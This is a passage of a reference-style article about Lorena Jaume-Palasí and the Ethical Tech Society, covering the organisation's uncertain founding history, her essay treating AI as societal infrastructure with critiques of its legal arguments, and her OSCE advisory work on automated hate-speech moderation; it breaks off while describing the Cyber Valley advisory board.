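# The Ethical Tech Society: Lorena Jaume-Palasí's organisation and its research agenda

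## How the organisation was founded and what it set out to do

The researcher Lorena Jaume-Palasí founded the Ethical Tech Society, a non-profit organisation, in Berlin around 2018. It studies how automation and digitisation affect societies, mostly from the perspective of ethics and legal philosophy. Jaume-Palasí had earlier co-founded AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions.

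Both organisations deal with algorithmic systems. An algorithmic system is software that sorts, predicts or decides using formal rules or patterns learned from data, together with the data and procedures around it. Jaume-Palasí uses the term more or less interchangeably with "artificial intelligence". In CIDOB's *Conversación con Lorena Jaume Palasí* (2021), an interview for the yearbook of a Barcelona think tank, she explained that such systems build statistical profiles, which leave out what is particular to a person so that the person fits into a collective as a generic member. For example, a job centre might use software to estimate an applicant's chance of finding work. The software compares the applicant's age, training and months out of work with the records of thousands of earlier applicants, but it has no record of why the applicant left their last job.

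Automated decision-making, or ADM, is AlgorithmWatch's term for handing all or part of a decision to an automated system, and it includes the social setting in which people use that system. *The ADM Manifesto*, AlgorithmWatch's founding text, used the older phrase "algorithmic decision making" and defined it as a chain of steps. People design procedures for gathering data and then gather it. They design algorithms to analyse the data and interpret the results using a model that people have defined. The algorithms then act automatically on that interpretation, following a decision model that people have also defined.

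In the job centre, somebody decides that the intake form will ask about childcare but not the local bus service. A programmer chooses how to estimate the applicant's chances. Somebody else decides that anything under 25 per cent counts as "low", and a manager decides that applicants rated "low" get no place on a training course. Most of these choices lie outside the algorithm in the narrow sense, which helps to explain why the manifesto holds the creator of an ADM process responsible for its results and adds that the designer is not its only creator. The definition ends in automatic action, so read strictly it would exclude software that only advises a caseworker. AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement* is broader and also covers processes that predict or prescribe what people do.

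### From internet governance to AlgorithmWatch

Jaume-Palasí came to the subject through philosophy and internet policy. An early author profile, Internet Policy Review's *Lorena Jaume-Palasi*, describes her as a doctoral researcher in practical philosophy at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, working on moral conflicts and, from a legal-philosophical angle, on privacy and anonymity. She also coordinated input on global internet governance at the Internet & Society Collaboratory in Berlin. Internet governance is the process by which governments, companies, engineers and civil society settle the rules for running the internet, and the United Nations has a standing venue for it, the Internet Governance Forum. Jaume-Palasí ran the secretariat of the forum's German section and co-founded one of its working groups, the Dynamic Coalition on Publicness. The OSCE, the European security organisation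 for which she later chaired an expert group, also lists her as a co-founder of the Internet Governance Forum Academy. Her later view of software as infrastructure may have started in these years, when she worked on a network that everybody shares and no single user controls, though this is conjecture.

She moved in the same circles as Matthias Spielkamp, the journalist who became AlgorithmWatch's other public face. She wrote occasionally for iRights.info, an online magazine on copyright that Spielkamp had co-founded and published, and he sat on the steering committee of the German forum whose secretariat she ran. AlgorithmWatch names four founders, Jaume-Palasí, Spielkamp, Katharina Anna Zweig and Lorenz Matzat, a data journalist and software entrepreneur. Spielkamp (2017), in *AlgorithmWatch*, described the four as a journalist, a data journalist, a data scientist and a philosopher, who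 must be Jaume-Palasí.

The founders launched AlgorithmWatch on 4 May 2016 with a short notice promising position papers, background and news on algorithmic decisions (AlgorithmWatch, 2016). The idea had come from a report by Nick Diakopoulos on "algorithmic accountability reporting", in which he called for more work on how algorithms exercise power over people. According to *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, Bruns's (2025) notes on a keynote by Spielkamp, the founders saw room for a donor-funded body that would use the tools of investigative data journalism, and they worked without pay at first. A later AlgorithmWatch press release dates the co-founding to 2017 without explaining why. That date most likely refers to the setting up of a company.

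By September 2017, when she spoke in Kiel at the summer academy of Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority, Jaume-Palasí was *Geschäftsführerin*, or executive director. *Technikneutrale Ethik* (Jaume-Palasí, 2017), her talk there, had a subtitle that translates roughly as "why data protection falls so short", a pointed criticism to make to that audience. Data protection law is built around the rights of individuals, and the law's limits became a main theme of her later work.

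AlgorithmWatch received its first major honour, a Theodor Heuss Medal, in 2018. The award recognises civil courage and democratic engagement and is named after the first president of the Federal Republic of Germany. AlgorithmWatch (2018) announced the news in March, and the ceremony took place in Stuttgart that June. Two youth projects, aula and Jugend hackt, received the other medals, and the author Yvonne Hofstetter received the Theodor Heuss Prize. The citation, as reproduced by AlgorithmWatch (2018), honours "the organisation AlgorithmWatch" for its contribution to a nuanced view of algorithms and how they work.

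Several later biographies describe the medal as a personal award. The English text of re:publica's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*, a speaker profile for the 2019 edition of a Berlin conference on digital culture, says she received it for "her contribution". This may be a mistranslation of the German *ihren*, which can mean "her" or, when it refers to a feminine noun such as *Organisation*, "its". *Katharina Anna Zweig Wins 2019 Communicator Award*, from the German research funder DFG, credits the project "and its initiators", which is perhaps the fairest description. The medal recognised work that Jaume-Palasí had helped to start and was directing at the time. It is unrelated to The Ethical Tech Society, although most profiles of her as that organisation's founder mention it.

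### When and why she moved on

No founding announcement for The Ethical Tech Society has been found, so its founding date has to be inferred from Lorena Jaume-Palasí's job titles. The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) records the naming of 52 members to a new advisory group on 14 June 2018. AlgorithmWatch held one of the seats as an institution, and Jaume-Palasí was its representative. RightsCon's *Lorena Jaume-Palasi*, a biography for a digital-rights conference, is consistent with this, since it mentions an honour from 2018 and still lists her as AlgorithmWatch's executive director.

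The new organisation existed by 6 September 2019, when the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle ran a short film about it, *Do ethics and algorithms go together?* (2019).

A reasonable guess is that Jaume-Palasí moved from AlgorithmWatch to The Ethical Tech Society in autumn 2018. AlgorithmWatch later added to its notice about the Commission's group that it had not been a member since October 2018. Cyber Valley's *Lorena Jaume-Palasi*, a profile from a research cluster in south-west Germany, lists her as chief executive of The Ethical Tech Society and a member of the same group, so she seems to have stayed on or rejoined after AlgorithmWatch gave up its seat. This doesn't establish when she founded the Society, since she could have set it up while she was still running AlgorithmWatch. Revista IDEES's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí* says she founded it "shortly after" AlgorithmWatch, which could mean before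 or after she left.

Somebody probably updated Jaume-Palasí's profile on the re:publica 2018 website after the conference in early May. The profile calls her the founder of The Ethical Tech Society, which seems to point to an earlier date, but it also reports the medal as already awarded, in the wording of the June citation, and it matches her profile for the following year.

Sources also differ slightly on whether Jaume-Palasí founded the organisation alone. Most profiles call her the founder. CIDOB calls her *cofundadora* (co-founder) of AlgorithmWatch "and of the Ethical Tech Society", which would imply at least one partner, but the interviewer may have just used the same noun for both organisations. No source names a second founder.

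Neither Jaume-Palasí nor AlgorithmWatch has given a reason for her departure in any source found. The page that names the four founders lists Matzat and Spielkamp as running the company, without explaining her absence. By contrast, when Matzat gave up his share in 2024, AlgorithmWatch (2024) published a notice explaining that he wanted to concentrate on a new company. Of the four founders, only Spielkamp now appears on AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* page. Jaume-Palasí's later arguments differ from AlgorithmWatch's approach, but there is no evidence on record that she left over a disagreement about ideas.

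### Two mission statements, one added word

AlgorithmWatch and The Ethical Tech Society described their purposes in German sentences so similar that the second looks like a revision of the first. According to the biography that accompanied Jaume-Palasí's 2017 talk, AlgorithmWatch aims to look at (*betrachten*) algorithmic processes of automation and place them (*einordnen*) in terms of their relevance to society. According to the re:publica profile, The Ethical Tech Society aims to research (*erforschen*) processes of automation and digitisation and place them normatively (*normativ*) in terms of their relevance to society.

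The new sentence is broader because it replaces "algorithmic" with "digitisation". A government's move from paper files to an online portal would now fall within the remit even if no software ranks or scores anyone. The sentence also moves from looking at the subject, as a watchdog does, to researching it, which is more ambitious because it implies a body of theory. A later profile, NEXT Conference's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*, makes the same claim more openly by describing the organisation as "fact- and theory-based".

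The most important change is *normativ*. In this German usage, to place something is to say what kind of thing it is, how much it matters and whom it affects. A researcher can do that and stay descriptive. In the job centre, she could report how many applicants the software rates as "low", how often the rating is wrong and whether it falls more heavily on women over fifty. To place the software normatively, she must also judge it against a standard of what ought to be the case, for example by asking whether a public office should hand out training according to a predicted chance of success at all. Perhaps the people with the worst chances have the strongest claim to help, which would remain an open question even if the software were perfectly accurate.

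So the added word commits the organisation to judging systems by a standard it can defend to people who disagree. The mission statement does not name that standard. *Normativ* covers both legal and moral norms, and Jaume-Palasí works on both, so the task could be to check whether a system complies with existing law or to ask whether that law is any good. Her work leans towards the second. In the CIDOB interview she argued that European legal systems centre on the individual, and that democracies still have much to do before they can regulate the common good in this new infrastructure.

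AlgorithmWatch also had values from the start, and it pursued them largely by explaining, networking and pressing for oversight. Its manifesto declares that automated decision-making is never neutral and demands an end to procedures that are black boxes to the people they affect. Its English mission statement describes a "research and advocacy organisation" that points out ethical conflicts. The Ethical Tech Society's sentence about its aims does not mention advocacy and makes the value judgement part of the research.

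Both sentences come from speaker biographies rather than a charter, so the adverb *normativ* may be weak evidence of the organisation's aims. The biographies share whole sentences about Jaume-Palasí's research interests, so she or somebody close to her probably adapted one from the other. The English version of the re:publica profile omits *normativ* and mentions only research into these processes "with regards to their social relevance", so anyone who read about the organisation only in English would have missed the difference.

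Deutsche Welle's summary of its film described the organisation as campaigning for IT specialists to program ethical standards into algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with what Jaume-Palasí told CIDOB two years later, when she called it unrealistic to think that regulating technical processes would also regulate the social conflicts they generate. The broadcaster probably simplified her aims, and the German mission statement is the better guide to what she intended.

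### Legal form, money and present activity

Very little is known about The Ethical Tech Society as an institution. Its profiles describe it as *gemeinnützig*, a German tax status for bodies that serve the public good. Associations, foundations and companies can all hold this status, so it does not establish which of these the organisation is, or was. No legal notice or register entry has turned up online, but the German registers may well contain an entry, which would settle both the legal form and the founding date.

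Jaume-Palasí is the only person named in these profiles in connection with the organisation, variously as founder, executive director and chief executive. They list no employees, board members, funders or budget. The organisation may have had all of these, or been largely a name under which she worked.

AlgorithmWatch is far easier to document. It is a *gGmbH*, a limited company with charitable status. Its published articles of association (AlgorithmWatch, 2023) give its seat as Berlin and list its charitable purposes, which include research, education and development cooperation. According to Bruns's notes on Spielkamp's keynote, its money comes from private foundations, German, Swiss and EU public bodies, and its members.

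It is also unclear whether The Ethical Tech Society is still active. The CIDOB yearbook for 2021 lists Jaume-Palasí as the organisation's executive director, and an Oxfam podcast, from a series that began in August 2022, introduced it as her most recently founded NGO. Her undated NEXT Conference profile still lists her as founder and executive director. No closure notice or recent sign of activity under the organisation's name has surfaced.

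## The central argument: artificial intelligence as infrastructure

Jaume-Palasí gave the fullest account of her thinking in *Societies in the automation era*, an essay that the Catalan magazine IDEES published on 19 February 2020. The page also names Araya Peralta, but IDEES's *Araya Peralta* describes Peralta as the artist who illustrated that issue, so Jaume-Palasí is the sole author. She probably began writing at least a year earlier, since a footnote records that she looked up a newspaper article on 4 January 2019, a few months after she seems to have left AlgorithmWatch. Only the author's note mentions The Ethical Tech Society, so the argument is more safely treated as hers than as the organisation's official position. Still, the essay is the closest thing on record to the theory promised in the organisation's mission statement.

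Jaume-Palasí argues that algorithmic systems deal with people as members of groups. Once such a system mediates between everyone involved in a process, it works as infrastructure and shapes what whole populations can do. Western law mostly deals with harm to individuals, so it does not cover damage that these systems do to society.

### Personalisation as classification

Jaume-Palasí's first example is microtargeting, the practice of aiming adverts at very narrow audiences. A woman who sees an advert for a folding pushchair may feel that somebody picked it for her. According to Jaume-Palasí, the advertiser has only placed her in several categories at once, such as renters, people under 35, train commuters and people who recently searched for prams. The combination is specific enough to seem personal, but many others share it. The group may have no name in ordinary social life, so she may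 never learn that she belongs to it.

This describes well how advertisers work, and it supports the claim that personalisation is a kind of classification. But Jaume-Palasí goes further and writes that the identity of individuals is "no longer relevant", which can't be true of a face-recognition gate at an airport, because its purpose is to establish who someone is. A system that calculates by group can also still affect people individually. Car insurers, for example, have long set prices by group, but each driver pays their own premium.

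She adds that harmful systems mainly discriminate against collectives, without visible damage to any individual. Her only citation for this is *The Individual in the Big Data Era*, a chapter by the privacy scholar van der Sloot. He mainly argues that people rarely notice, and can rarely prove, what large-scale data collection does to them. He asks, for example, what concrete harm the US National Security Agency's data gathering did to ordinary citizens. He also describes theorists who object to banks and insurers using stigmatising group profiles at all, regardless of who is in the group. He therefore supports the general direction of her claim, but individuals can still suffer harm that nobody can prove.

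### What would make software infrastructure

People usually mean one of two things by infrastructure. Hard infrastructure is the stable physical equipment that lets people, goods and ideas move. Soft infrastructure is the institutions, laws and administrative procedures that keep a society's services running. Jaume-Palasí adds a third kind, immaterial infrastructure, which is a layer of software that permanently mediates between everyone involved in a process. A job centre, for example, has all three kinds.

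| Kind | What makes it stable | In a job centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Its physical structure | The building, the power supply, the phone lines |
| Soft | Its procedures | Benefit law and the rules for awarding training courses |
| Immaterial | A formal mathematical structure, even though the code keeps changing | The software that rates every applicant |

Infrastructure is also modular. She illustrates this for soft infrastructure with the work of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who wrote about the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Officials divided the extermination of the Jews into administrative steps, and each was responsible for only one, which let them keep a moral distance from the outcome. Software developers also split a process into steps, but they follow technical requirements, which may not match the administrative or social meaning of the process. The person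 who cleans the job centre's data may not know that a "low" rating denies an applicant a training course.

Infrastructures depend on one another as well. Telephone networks need electricity, and software needs cables and hardware.

The last trait is that a single household or company can't supply infrastructure for itself. Jaume-Palasí borrows an example from the economist Walter Buhr, who says bread is not an infrastructure good because anyone can bake it. A household can likewise buy solar panels but not a power grid. The comparison with artificial intelligence is weakest here. She writes that AI has "many of these aspects" but never shows that it has this one. Some AI software lacks it, since a student can train a small model on a laptop and anybody can download capable models that companies publish.

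Jaume-Palasí's statement that AI is infrastructure and "not a product" is too strong. Her definition suggests a better test, whether the software permanently mediates between all the parties. Social media, one of her examples, passes because the platform fixes the format and timing of contact between people. Rating software that every applicant has to go through would also pass. A translation app that one caseworker uses occasionally would not, even if it ran on a similar model. By this test, "infrastructure" describes how people use a system rather than what kind of technology it is, and a system can become infrastructure gradually as more offices adopt it and drop the alternatives. An assessor who examined it when the first office bought it would have seen an ordinary product.

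During the Covid-19 pandemic, Jaume-Palasí told CIDOB that digital infrastructure a government builds in a crisis will outlast the crisis, as a motorway would. Because crises widen inequality, she argued, the infrastructure will prolong that inequality.

She also argues that software does more than carry out the law. Suppose the law requires a job centre to offer training according to need. The software can only use what the job centre has recorded, and its designers must turn "need" into something a computer can calculate. They may choose the predicted chance of finding work, which is not the same as need. Parliament can then forbid that choice, so law and software limit each other. In her account, a software system optimises for one value at the expense of others, and its designers' ideas of efficiency and fairness become a second set of norms alongside the legal ones.

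### How a standard leaves people out

If infrastructure consists of standards, whoever sets the standards has power over everyone who depends on them. Jaume-Palasí takes this from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the word *dispositif*, or apparatus, for a network of buildings, laws, administrative measures and ideas through which power operates. She also recounts how, in the 1930s, technical experts in America and Europe hoped rational planning of infrastructure would take the subjectivity out of politics. By the 1970s, citizens were demanding a say in infrastructure projects and questioning whether such projects had ever been neutral. She calls AI a technology for planning the future and thinks it needs the same scrutiny.

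Jaume-Palasí gives examples from the street. A short green light for pedestrians keeps cars moving but makes crossing harder for older people. An underpass too low for buses admits mainly people with private cars, and those who can only afford public transport have to find another way. The underpass resembles the political theorist Langdon Winner's famous 1980 story about low bridges on Long Island, New York. Later scholars disputed whether the planner had meant to keep buses out. Jaume-Palasí's argument doesn't depend on intention, since the low ceiling excludes bus passengers whatever the engineer had in mind.

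She compares the underpass with an automatic soap dispenser that failed to detect darker skin because it relied on near-infrared light. The developers and testers had lighter skin, so the fault went unnoticed for a long time. In both cases, somebody built an assumption about the typical user into a standard.

The two cases show well how a standard can disadvantage a group without anyone making a decision about a particular person. But they don't show a harm that exists apart from individuals, since the bus passenger can't get across and the person at the sink can't wash their hands. Skin colour is also a familiar subject of discrimination law. The soap dispenser is a poor example of immaterial infrastructure, because it is a product with a bad sensor and doesn't mediate between people.

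In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021), a legal scholar at KU Leuven, distinguishes collective harm, which is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, from societal harm, which is damage to an interest that everyone shares. When a biased face-recognition system misidentifies people of colour, each person it wrongs suffers individual harm, and together they suffer collective harm. Everyone, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is societal harm. By this standard, the underpass and the dispenser are mainly cases of collective harm. They could add up to societal harm if such designs became common enough, but Jaume-Palasí doesn't make that case, and she tends to use "collective" and "societal" interchangeably.

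### Law that looks for one victim at a time

Jaume-Palasí calls the legal side of the problem methodological individualism, by which she means the habit of assessing harm and granting redress person by person. Social scientists usually use the phrase for explaining social events through the actions of individuals.

She traces the habit to a change in how philosophers justified political power. In older theories, citizens had duties to society and their rights followed from those duties. Constitutional thinkers reversed the order and held that a state was legitimate if it protected individual rights. She thinks this reversal obscured what the rights were for. In her reading of Thomas Hobbes, people accept limits on their liberties to end a war of all against all, which makes rights a means of living together.

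Jaume-Palasí argues that autonomy comes from the structure in which someone holds a right as well as from the right itself. She illustrates this by comparing vervet monkeys, whose dominant females eat first and for longest, with a pet dog, which eats alone and shares with nobody. The dog depends on a master for everything, though someone who counted only individual benefits might call it freer than the monkeys.

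Van der Sloot supplies legal detail that Jaume-Palasí's essay lacks, and it closely matches the pattern she describes. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Court of Human Rights normally accepts privacy complaints only from natural persons whom a measure has directly and significantly affected. It turns away people who object to the mere existence of a law or who sue on behalf of society. States may complain about one another, but they had done so only about 20 times, compared with tens of thousands of individual complaints.

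But van der Sloot's history also counts against Jaume-Palasí's claim that methodological individualism is "inherent" in Western law. According to him, the Convention's drafters were mainly concerned with preventing abuse of power, a general interest, and they allowed groups and non-governmental organisations to complain. The narrower focus on individuals developed later, largely in the case law, so judges can presumably widen it again. The court has also made exceptions, for instance for people who might be under secret surveillance and cannot find out. In April 2024, in a case about Swiss climate policy, it accepted a complaint from an association of older women while rejecting those of four individual members.

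The Strava map is her best evidence that the individual approach can miss dangers. Strava, a fitness-tracking app, anonymised its users' data and published a map of their activity around the world. In places such as Helmand province in Afghanistan, almost the only users were foreign soldiers, so the map revealed the outlines of their bases. A privacy officer who asked only whether a reader could identify a particular runner might well have approved the map, because the danger came from the runners' combined activity.

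The Strava case also has limits as an example. The map displayed data but didn't sort, score or decide anything. The army at risk could order its soldiers to switch off their watches, whereas applicants at a job centre have no such power. An ordinary security review might also have caught the problem without any theory of society. The burglary-prediction software that German data protection authorities let police use because it processed no personal data may be a better example.

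Smuha's explanation of why individual remedies fail doesn't require the harm to be victimless. People often don't know that a system has wronged them. If they do know, the damage to each may be too small to justify a lawsuit, even when the damage to society is large. Or they have agreed to the practice in exchange for some benefit. This explanation is easier to defend than the stronger claim that the harm isn't individual at all. It would also cover the soap dispenser, since few people would sue over such a small harm.

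In the CIDOB interview, Jaume-Palasí said it was hardly ethical to make users responsible for judging a technology, as privacy consent forms do. She argued that nobody can assume users will understand the terms, especially when the conditions are confusing, and that making the process transparent is not enough. She compared this to the arrival of the first cars in streets full of horses and pedestrians, before there were any traffic rules. Taken literally, her objection would rule out some consent that seems worth having, such as a patient's agreement to share records with a research project, but it is convincing as an objection to relying on consent alone. Smuha points out that even a careful reader can consent only for herself, so her consent does not protect others whom the later use of her data may harm. Van der Sloot gives the example of data about a hereditary disease, which also reveals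 something about the patient's relatives.

### Borrowing from spatial planning

Europe already has rules for judging infrastructure by its effect on society, and Jaume-Palasí proposes applying them to algorithmic systems. The rules come from spatial planning, which governments use to decide where roads, railways and power lines should go. European planning ministers began meeting under the Council of Europe in 1970, and their work led to guiding principles in 2000. The European Union produced a similar framework in 1999. Jaume-Palasí's criteria, drawn from such policies, include social cohesion, diversity, the preservation of cultures, stable and continuous access to public services, a balanced economy, sustainability, and the needs of defence and civil protection.

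The job centre can illustrate her argument, though her essay doesn't work through an example. Suppose the rating software is accurate, lawful in its use of data and equally reliable for men and women, and any applicant can see and contest their rating. An assessor who looked only at individual rights might find nothing to object to. A planner using her criteria would ask what happens to a town where the mine has closed and the software correctly rates most of the unemployed as "low". If they can't get places on courses, the local college may stop teaching, leaving even people with good ratings nowhere to train. The planner would also check whether applicants lose access when the supplier updates the model or goes bankrupt, and whether the software steers everyone in the region towards the same few occupations.

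These are good questions, and a rights assessor would have no particular reason to raise them. The difficulty comes when the answers conflict. Suppose the office has 100 course places to divide between the mining town and a busy port. In the port, 60% of trainees get a job they would not have found without the course, compared with 30% in the mining town. Giving every place to the port produces 60 extra jobs, while an even split produces 45. The split is better for social cohesion, but the list of criteria gives no way to decide whether that is worth 15 fewer jobs.

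Planners constantly face such conflicts and deal with them partly through procedure, with public consultations, elected councils and courts. Jaume-Palasí adopts the criteria but says little about the procedure. Smuha, who borrows from environmental law instead, fills much of this gap. She proposes public impact assessments that anyone could comment on, a public body to monitor effects on society, and a right to challenge certain decisions in court without showing personal harm. She admits that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but thinks such an interest can be broken down into measurable parts.

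Jaume-Palasí's account of planning also contains some tension. She says that Europe has never thoroughly discussed how standardised roads, bridges and cables affect pluralist societies, then writes that European norms "fully" account for the collective impact of physical infrastructure. If the first statement is right, planners have not solved the problem she wants their criteria to solve.

### How much the law already covers

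Jaume-Palasí writes that most legal cultures can address the collective side of discrimination in only a few areas, such as labour law. This overstates the limits of European Union law, which since 2000 has banned indirect discrimination on grounds of race or ethnic origin in social protection, healthcare, education and housing as well as at work. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A 2004 directive extended protection against sex discrimination to goods and services.

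One leading discrimination case concerns infrastructure. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had installed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read easily, but at normal height elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma, complained. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held in *CHEZ* that she could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. The judges considered how a technical standard affected a whole neighbourhood, much as Jaume-Palasí recommends.

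The law does depend on protected grounds, however. These directives do not cover poverty, and outside employment they do not cover age, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Her account of microtargeting is useful here because software can create groups that no legislator has thought of, such as renters who commute by train and search for prams. If a lender charged all of them more, they could probably not claim discrimination unless the group overlapped heavily with one that the law protects. The law therefore leaves a gap, though a narrower one than she describes.

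Since she wrote, the EU has also passed two laws that address more than harm to individuals. The Digital Services Act obliges the largest online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections and public health. The AI Act requires the providers and users of some high-risk systems to assess effects on fundamental rights. *Safeguarding Citizens' Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Liljeblad, 2025) examines these provisions. Smuha criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for its focus on individual harm, partly because it did not let citizens report violations to the authorities. The final version does. But an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

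*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that EU rules still mainly address technical risks, illegal content and identifiable harm to individuals. They largely miss effects that build up from many lawful design decisions, such as how platforms rank and recommend things to millions of people. In an interview about the analysis, Heidi Lund, who wrote it, calls for better enforcement and use of existing laws rather than new legislation. The analysis is conceptual, and Lund acknowledges in it that there is little systematic measurement of the effects on trade. Although it is concerned with markets and trade, its diagnosis is close to Jaume-Palasí's.

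### What individual rights are for

A more basic reply to her argument is that individual rights exist to protect people from the collective. Van der Sloot notes that this purpose has united most theories of privacy. A government that judged its software only by social cohesion might accept serious harm to a few people for the sake of everyone else. A right is useful to those few because it doesn't give way just because harming them would benefit everyone else. Jaume-Palasí's own essay contains some of the best evidence for this reply. The 1930s planners she describes thought they were serving the common good, and the officials Arendt describes treated human beings as items in an administrative process.

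Her essay does not really answer the objection. She writes that a focus on individual rights is "ironically detrimental" to those rights because it neglects the conditions in which people exercise them. A year later, in the CIDOB interview, she was more careful and granted that individuals clearly need protection against decisions of the collective.

The scholars closest to her position also keep individual rights. Smuha regards human rights as essential and objects only to relying on private lawsuits to enforce them. In the later book *Privacy as Virtue*, van der Sloot proposes three layers of regulation. The first consists of minimum duties for anyone who processes data on a large scale, whether or not an individual has an interest at stake. The second consists of individual rights, and the third is an obligation to design data processing so that it promotes human flourishing, equality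 and freedom. Jaume-Palasí's planning criteria would fit most easily into the third layer. A job centre could then reserve places for the mining town, but a rejected applicant in the port could still demand a reason and appeal.

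## Advisory work and public events

No study, report, project or consultation response by The Ethical Tech Society has turned up. Cyber Valley's profile of Jaume-Palasí links to a website for the organisation, which may have carried some. The organisation's name appears mostly as her affiliation in advisory roles for other bodies and at public events. She was appointed to those roles as an individual, and there is no sign that anyone else from the organisation worked on them.

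### Automated removal of hate speech

The best-documented of these roles was at the OSCE, whose Representative on Freedom of the Media monitors press freedom in 57 countries. In 2019 the Representative's office began a project on how artificial intelligence affects freedom of expression. An undated OSCE page names Jaume-Palasí as chair of its expert group on hate speech. She probably took the post around March 2020, when the project's experts first met in Vienna (OSCE, 2020).

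A first set of recommendations came out that July in *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (Bukovska, 2020). Bukovska and 13 other named contributors, including Jaume-Palasí, drafted them, so they can't be read as Jaume-Palasí's own position.

The paper explains why detecting hate speech is hard to automate. International law requires states to ban the most severe forms, such as incitement to violence, and allows them to restrict others, such as threats. Some hateful speech stays lawful. Which category a remark belongs to depends on who made it, in what setting, and how likely it is to cause harm. Software that looks mainly at words misses much of this context. For example, a gay man may use a slur jokingly about himself, and a stranger may use the same slur to threaten him. A filter that treats the two posts alike will either remove the man's joke or leave the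 threat against him online.

Researchers had already found such errors. Bukovska cites a study of tweets in which detection software showed systematic bias against African-American English. In another test, a tool for scoring "toxic" language routinely rated drag queens' language as offensive as that of white supremacists.

In the paper, Bukovska recommended that governments restrict speech only where evidence shows a strict need, and that they make platforms assess how their systems affect human rights. Bukovska also recommended that companies publish figures on automated removals and give researchers and regulators more detailed access than ordinary users get. In March 2020 the large platforms began to rely more on software for moderation because the pandemic kept human moderators away, and many wrongful removals followed. Bukovska wanted the greater reliance on software to be strictly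 temporary.

Jaume-Palasí seems to have left before the project's second phase. The legal scholar Lorna Woods was chairing the hate-speech group by the time it held its workshop on 14 April 2021, and the final manual does not list Jaume-Palasí among its authors or experts. No explanation has surfaced, nor has the group's brief from her time as chair, so the nearest substitute is the 2021 brief. According to OSCE's *Expert workshop on hate speech* (2021), the group was to identify how automated detection harms people's rights, especially the free expression of marginalised groups, and to recommend remedies, but not to define hate speech.

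The participants' notes from that day describe drawbacks to the remedies. Training software on more representative examples would probably require collecting more data about the people it already treats badly. Asking those people to help fix it gives them unpaid work. Stricter rules on deletion might lead platforms to quietly rank posts lower instead, which gets much less scrutiny. The participants did think automation worked well for recognising copies of material that somebody had already judged, which also spares moderators from watching it again.

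The final manual, *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (Pirkova, Kettemann and colleagues, 2021), makes 14 key recommendations to governments. They include compulsory human rights assessments, independent audits, appeals with human review, and a right to opt out of automated decisions altogether. The Representative launched the manual in January 2022. It is not binding, and it carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the OSCE or its participating states.

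It is hard to tell whether any government changed its rules as a result. The EU's Digital Services Act contains similar duties, but the European Commission had proposed that law in December 2020, and the workshop participants were already discussing it. The OSCE continued the work under the heading "Healthy Online Information Spaces", and in October 2025 it launched another manual, on media freedom and large technology platforms (Forum on Information and Democracy, *Launch of OSCE Policy Manual*, 2025).

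### Who should judge speech

Jaume-Palasí doubted that platforms should be judging speech at all, whereas most of these recommendations are meant to help them judge it better. In her 2021 interview with CIDOB, she called platforms the *agora*, or public square, of the 21st century and said governments should regulate them as social infrastructure rather than as one more technology business. She argued that it made no sense to criticise these companies for lacking ethics while demanding that they become judges of the new social reality. She wanted a clear line between the powers of the state and those of the companies. She also worried about universities and even governments that run on Google's services, and gave Bhutan as an example.

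Some participants in the OSCE workshop made related points. One objected in a note that automated moderation hands private companies functions that belong to public authorities. Another doubted that transparency would achieve much where platforms alone decide the criteria. The manual is milder and calls on governments to ensure that the protection of human rights is "not fully outsourced or automated", wording that would still allow them to outsource most of it.

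The obvious difficulty is the volume of content. Pirkova and colleagues report that Facebook removed more than 20 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2020, about 217,000 a day. No court could hear that many cases. Parliaments could define illegal speech and courts could settle disputes, but a company would still make the first decision on nearly every post. Jaume-Palasí did not explain in the interview how her division of powers would work at this scale.

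Lawful abuse is an even harder case. A telephone company carries every call, however unpleasant. If a platform did the same, the abuse would stay up and some of its targets would leave, so their speech would suffer too. Even a platform that deleted nothing would influence the debate, because it chooses what to show first, which a telephone company doesn't. Calling platforms infrastructure is a good reason to want public rules for them, but it doesn't settle what the rules should be.

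She also said that democracies had never outsourced such powers to infrastructure companies, but Britain's private railway companies, for example, employed their own police forces until the state took over the railways in the late 1940s.

Her view of disinformation helps explain why she didn't want anybody to rule on what is true. She argued that people who spread disinformation are mostly expressing an identity and showing loyalty to a political side, and that confronting them radicalises them further. She believed democracy advances through disagreement more than through truth, so a democratic society should secure the conditions for many opinions to meet. She included emotional exchange in this because it can lead to empathy between people whom argument has driven apart.

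The claim about confrontation is doubtful as a general rule. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that made false beliefs stronger. However, they studied ordinary survey participants, and committed conspiracy theorists may react differently. Some falsehoods also have little to do with identity, such as a wrong polling date, where a voter just needs the right one.

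In the interview, Jaume-Palasí also rejected the idea that the internet had ever been open to everyone. She said that parts of the world have so little online content in local languages that social networks are the only place where some people can communicate digitally at all. Detection software is also likely to be worst in languages with few training examples. This makes the OSCE group's problem look more serious, because the people most exposed to wrongful removal may be those who have no other place to communicate online.

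### The Cyber Valley board

The research cluster Cyber Valley set up its Public Advisory Board after students occupied a lecture hall at the University of Tübingen on 29 November 2018. The cluster's partners included Amazon, BMW, Daimler and Bosch. *BM75* (2018), a statement of support from the European Students' Union (ESU), describes a protest against underfunding and prestige projects, triggered by Cyber Valley. According to Cyber Valley's retrospective *2018* (2026), the main slogan was "Amazon not in Tübingen!", and the students also feared weapons research and rising rents.

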